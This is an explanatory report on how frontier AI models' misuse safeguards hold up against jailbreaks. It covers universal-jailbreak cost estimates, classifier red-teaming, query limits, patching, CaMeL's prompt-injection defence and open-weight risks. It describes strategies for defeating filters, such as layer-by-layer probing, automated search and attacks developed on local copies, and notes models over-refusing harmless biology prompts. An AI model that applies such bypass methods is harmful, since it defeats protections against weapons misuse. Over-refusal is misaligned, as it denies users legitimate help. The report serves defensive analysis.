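More capable models did not reliably have better safeguards. In data from a public contest, a model's score on a hard science exam explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. Panfilov and colleagues found a stronger link, but their attackers were language models with 25 attempts each, while the contest's attackers were people. Davies credits improvements in safeguards mainly to deliberate investment by companies, and adds that attackers have responded to each advance with more sophisticated methods.

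### The price of a universal jailbreak

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured in dollars how much it costs to break a model. The team works with FAR AI and includes Pelrine, who beat KataGo by hand. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

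The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. To count as a universal jailbreak, a combination had to pass three rounds in at least one domain. It had to succeed on at least four of eight requests, then on half of 24 new ones, and finally on 75 per cent of the domain's full set of 72. The table gives the results from July 2026.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost per jailbreak found at random |
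|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The costs in the table are total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker who wants only one would pay more, because they must confirm that it works reliably and because near-copies of the same jailbreak lower the average. Allowing for this, Timm and colleagues estimate that a first jailbreak would cost $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

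These ranges exclude biology, where no combination qualified on any of the four models. FAR AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is therefore misleading when it gives $58 as the price of harmful information from Grok 4.5 in "every domain we tested".

The result for biology may also look better than it should. Human reviewers found that the automated judges had missed a third of the successful biology attacks in the sample. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67 per cent and fall short of the 75 per cent needed to pass the test. This made the bar harder to reach than 75 per cent suggests, although the same method still found ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3.

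For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers could give only a lower bound of $14,200 on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. They found none among 1,000 random combinations, but that result is still compatible with a true share of about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 330 combinations on average to find one. The researchers give the same bound for every model and domain where they found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5, so it reflects the size of the test. A test ten times as large with no successes would have produced a bound about ten times as high.

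The bound also applies only to attackers who use this toolkit at random. The study tested only static attacks. Timm and colleagues left out methods that learn from a model's replies because running them at this scale would have cost too much, but they acknowledge that such methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models.

A US government test was less reassuring about all four companies' chatbots. According to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), investigators from the Government Accountability Office tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in May 2026 and got detailed plans for bombings and attacks on the power grid in less than half a day. Their task was easier than FAR AI's because they needed only a few answers, not a method that works on most requests, but a few answers may be all an attacker wants.

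Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that FAR AI's results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment" of Gemini, because jailbreaks differ in severity. He is partly right. The study checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct, and some jailbreaks make a model's answers less accurate. In Anthropic's tests on a difficult multiple-choice science exam, where guessing would score about 25 per cent, one jailbreak cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74 per cent to 49 per cent and another cut it to 32 per cent.

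The objection is a weaker defence of Gemini's position in the ranking. All four models faced the same attacks, and severity alone does not explain why hundreds of combinations worked on two of them and none worked on the others. Timm and colleagues also cite research suggesting that more capable models lose less accuracy when jailbroken.

Expert guidance made attacks much more successful, but mostly against the same weak points. The ten pairings of Grok or Gemini with a domain ranked in almost the same order by success rate whether the attacks were random combinations or expert-guided (rank correlation 0.93). In this case, a weak attacker's results predicted well where a stronger one would do best, though both used the same building blocks.

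Newer models also differ widely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds:

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates cannot be compared directly with FAR AI's prices, because one success on one request is a much weaker result than a universal jailbreak. They are still high enough for repeated attempts to matter. If each attempt independently had a 1.4 per cent chance of success, 50 attempts would produce at least one success about half the time.

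### Anthropic's filters

The best-defended models in FAR AI's test came from companies that had spent more than a year building layers of safeguards. One of Anthropic's layers is Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filter models trained on examples that other models write from a list of what is allowed and forbidden. In a 2025 test, people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a system with these filters and found one universal jailbreak. The filters added 23 per cent to the computation needed to run the model and refused 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic, which made them hard to use widely.

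In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) aimed to strengthen the filters and reduce the computation they need. The old system checked the user's message and the model's answer separately, so an attacker could make each look harmless on its own. The new one checks the answer together with the message. A later version saves computation by having a small filter check everything and pass about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one.

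Paid red-teamers tried to find attacks that would get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a serious flaw is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Filters | Queries by red-teamers | Serious flaws | Flaws per million queries | Attacks that answered all eight |
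|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Joint check | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Joint check in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |

The red-teamers found only 20 serious flaws, so part of the apparent improvement could be chance. The times they reported are further evidence of progress. The four attacks that got answers to every question under the old system took an average of 27 hours each, while the one that did so under the joint check took 100 hours.

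Despite the zero in the last row, stronger attackers found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system. They were experts from outside the paid programme, and they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

The final version adds a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity while the model writes. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on this version, no one found a way to get all eight answers in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. It had the lowest rate of serious flaws of any version, flagged 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic, and needed about one-fortieth of the joint check's computation. The joint check used about 50 per cent more computation than the old filters, so if those filters added 23 per cent to the computation needed to run a model, the final version adds a little under 1 per cent.

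A model with a low average refusal rate can still often refuse harmless requests from particular users. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models respond to a fixed set of biology prompts. One Anthropic model answered about 37 per cent of the harmless prompts until early November 2026, when the share jumped to about 57 per cent. Filters may be one reason for the unanswered prompts, but models also refuse requests without them. A biologist could find such a model frustrating even if it refused almost nothing else. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so a developer cannot reach the top by blocking everything.

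In 2026, researchers reported that an automated search had defeated a deployed version of Anthropic's filters for about $330 and 660,000 queries, using accounts that were exempt from banning. That is far below FAR AI's bound of $14,200 for Claude Fable 5. The safeguards may have been different versions, but the attacks also differed, since the automated search learned from its results while FAR AI tried random combinations.

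Because of the exemption, the experiment tested the filters without the rest of the service's defences. An ordinary customer who sent hundreds of thousands of suspicious queries would risk losing the account long before the search finished. If the filters blocked half the queries and the company closed each account after 100 blocked messages, the attacker would need about 3,300 accounts. At $5 each, these would cost $16,500, or 50 times as much as the queries. The search cost very little without bans, but nobody has shown that bans would have stopped it.

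### Limits on attempts

A filter checks one exchange at a time, so it does little to stop an attacker who can keep trying. Limiting the number of attempts addresses this directly. If an attack works once in 10,000 attempts, someone limited to ten has about a 0.1 per cent chance of success.

The limit protects much less against people who have many accounts or who cooperate. An attacker with 1,000 accounts can make 10,000 attempts and has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If 10,000 people make ten attempts each, about ten of them will succeed, and any of those ten can publish a prompt that worked. If that prompt keeps working as often as Hughes and colleagues' saved prompts did on average, nearly everyone who copies it will succeed within their own ten attempts.

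A company also has to decide what counts as an attempt. Some honest customers send thousands of messages a day, so a limit on all messages would have to be high. A limit on blocked messages is more practical, and it can be stricter if the filter rarely blocks harmless messages. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.05 per cent of harmless messages, and the company closes an account after ten blocks. A customer who sends 10,000 harmless messages will have five blocked on average, and about 3 per cent of such customers will lose their accounts. If the filter wrongly blocks 0.38 per cent, the average rises to 38 and nearly all such customers will lose their accounts.

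Several layers of filters can multiply the number of attempts an attacker needs. If two independent filters each miss one attack in 100, only one in 10,000 gets past both. But an attacker who can tell which filter blocked a message can work on the filters one at a time, and may need only about 200 attempts if the methods that beat each one can be combined. A company can make this harder by giving the same response whichever filter blocked the message.

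Companies can also look for patterns across queries and accounts. Unlike ordinary use, an automated search tends to produce large numbers of similar messages, many of them blocked. Monitoring can catch slower misuse too. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which Anthropic found and blocked scientists using Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons.

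Attackers can avoid much of the effect of query limits by developing an attack on a model they run themselves, where nobody counts their attempts. Many of these attacks fail on the commercial service, but each one that works there needs only a few queries. Query limits also do little to stop an expert who can work out an attack by reasoning about the system and testing it occasionally.

### Repairs after release

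A company that hosts its own model can repair it for every user at once, which makes a shared attack less valuable. The AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 soon after its release in early June 2026 because of a jailbreak for cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic addressed the problem and made the model available again worldwide on July 1. FAR AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks later, so its clean result applies to the repaired model.

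How much a repair helps depends on how quickly it arrives and how many variations of the attack it covers. If an attack takes seven hours to find and the company blocks it within a day, the attacker has to keep finding new ones. If the same attack works for a month, thousands of people can use it.

Companies often block the exact wording of a well-known jailbreak without removing the weakness behind it. Timm and colleagues expected this, so they wrote new versions of published attacks using the same ideas. Many combinations of these rewritten attacks still worked on Grok and Gemini. Similarly, KataGo's developers trained the program on known rings, but it remained vulnerable to new ones.

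Progress in one area can also hide a lack of progress in others. Grok 4.5 no longer had the ten universal biology jailbreaks found with expert guidance on Grok 4.3, but in the other four domains it had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

### Making the flaw harmless

Another approach is to accept that an attacker will sometimes fool the model and to restrict what can happen next. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described CaMeL, a system that uses this approach to protect software agents from prompt injection.

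Suppose a user asks an agent to find a client's address in some meeting notes and send the client a report. In CaMeL, one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan for the whole task as a short program. Another model reads the notes and extracts the address, but has no access to email or other tools. Hidden instructions in the notes therefore cannot add a step to the plan, such as forwarding the user's inbox.

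An attacker might still change the address a report is sent to. CaMeL therefore records where each piece of information came from and checks that source against a set of rules before acting. A rule might forbid sending a confidential report to an address found in a document that outsiders can edit, or require the user to approve it first.

With a filter, the attacker's chance of success depends on how often the filter fails, and the attacker can raise that chance by trying repeatedly or searching for an input the filter misses. Under CaMeL, the model that reads the notes can't take a forbidden action even if it follows every hidden instruction. More attempts don't help unless the attacker finds a mistake in the rules or in the ordinary software that enforces them.

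This protection also limits what the agent can do. On the AgentDojo tests, an agent protected by CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected agent. CaMeL is least suited to open-ended jobs, in which the text the agent reads has to determine its next action. Frequent requests for approval can also lead users to approve them without reading.

This design also does not protect the content of an answer. If the user asks for a summary of a web page, an attacker who controls the page may still be able to make the summary false. The design does not protect against jailbreaks either, because the user giving the instructions is the attacker, and the harmful result is usually the text itself.

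### Models with public weights

Almost all these safeguards depend on the company controlling the computers that run the model. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy without filters, limits on attempts, monitoring or an account that the company can close. They can also train the copy to stop refusing requests, which AISI describes as cheap and technically basic. The company can release a repaired version, but it cannot recall the copies people already have. CaMeL can still protect someone who runs an open model as an agent and wants the protection, but it does not stop someone who wants to misuse the model.

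Even the safeguards built into such models may be weak. FAR AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open model, 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every area tested. A public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model worked on the new one without changes.

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing certain material from its training data. AISI reports early evidence that this can prevent harmful abilities while preserving useful ones, but it is unclear how precise or effective the method is.

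Open models also limit how long safeguards on closed ones can keep a dangerous ability out of reach. AISI put the gap in ability between the best closed and open models at four to eight months. Strong safeguards can delay misuse for about that long, which gives governments and companies some time to prepare. After that, an attacker may be able to use an open model instead of breaking the closed one's safeguards.
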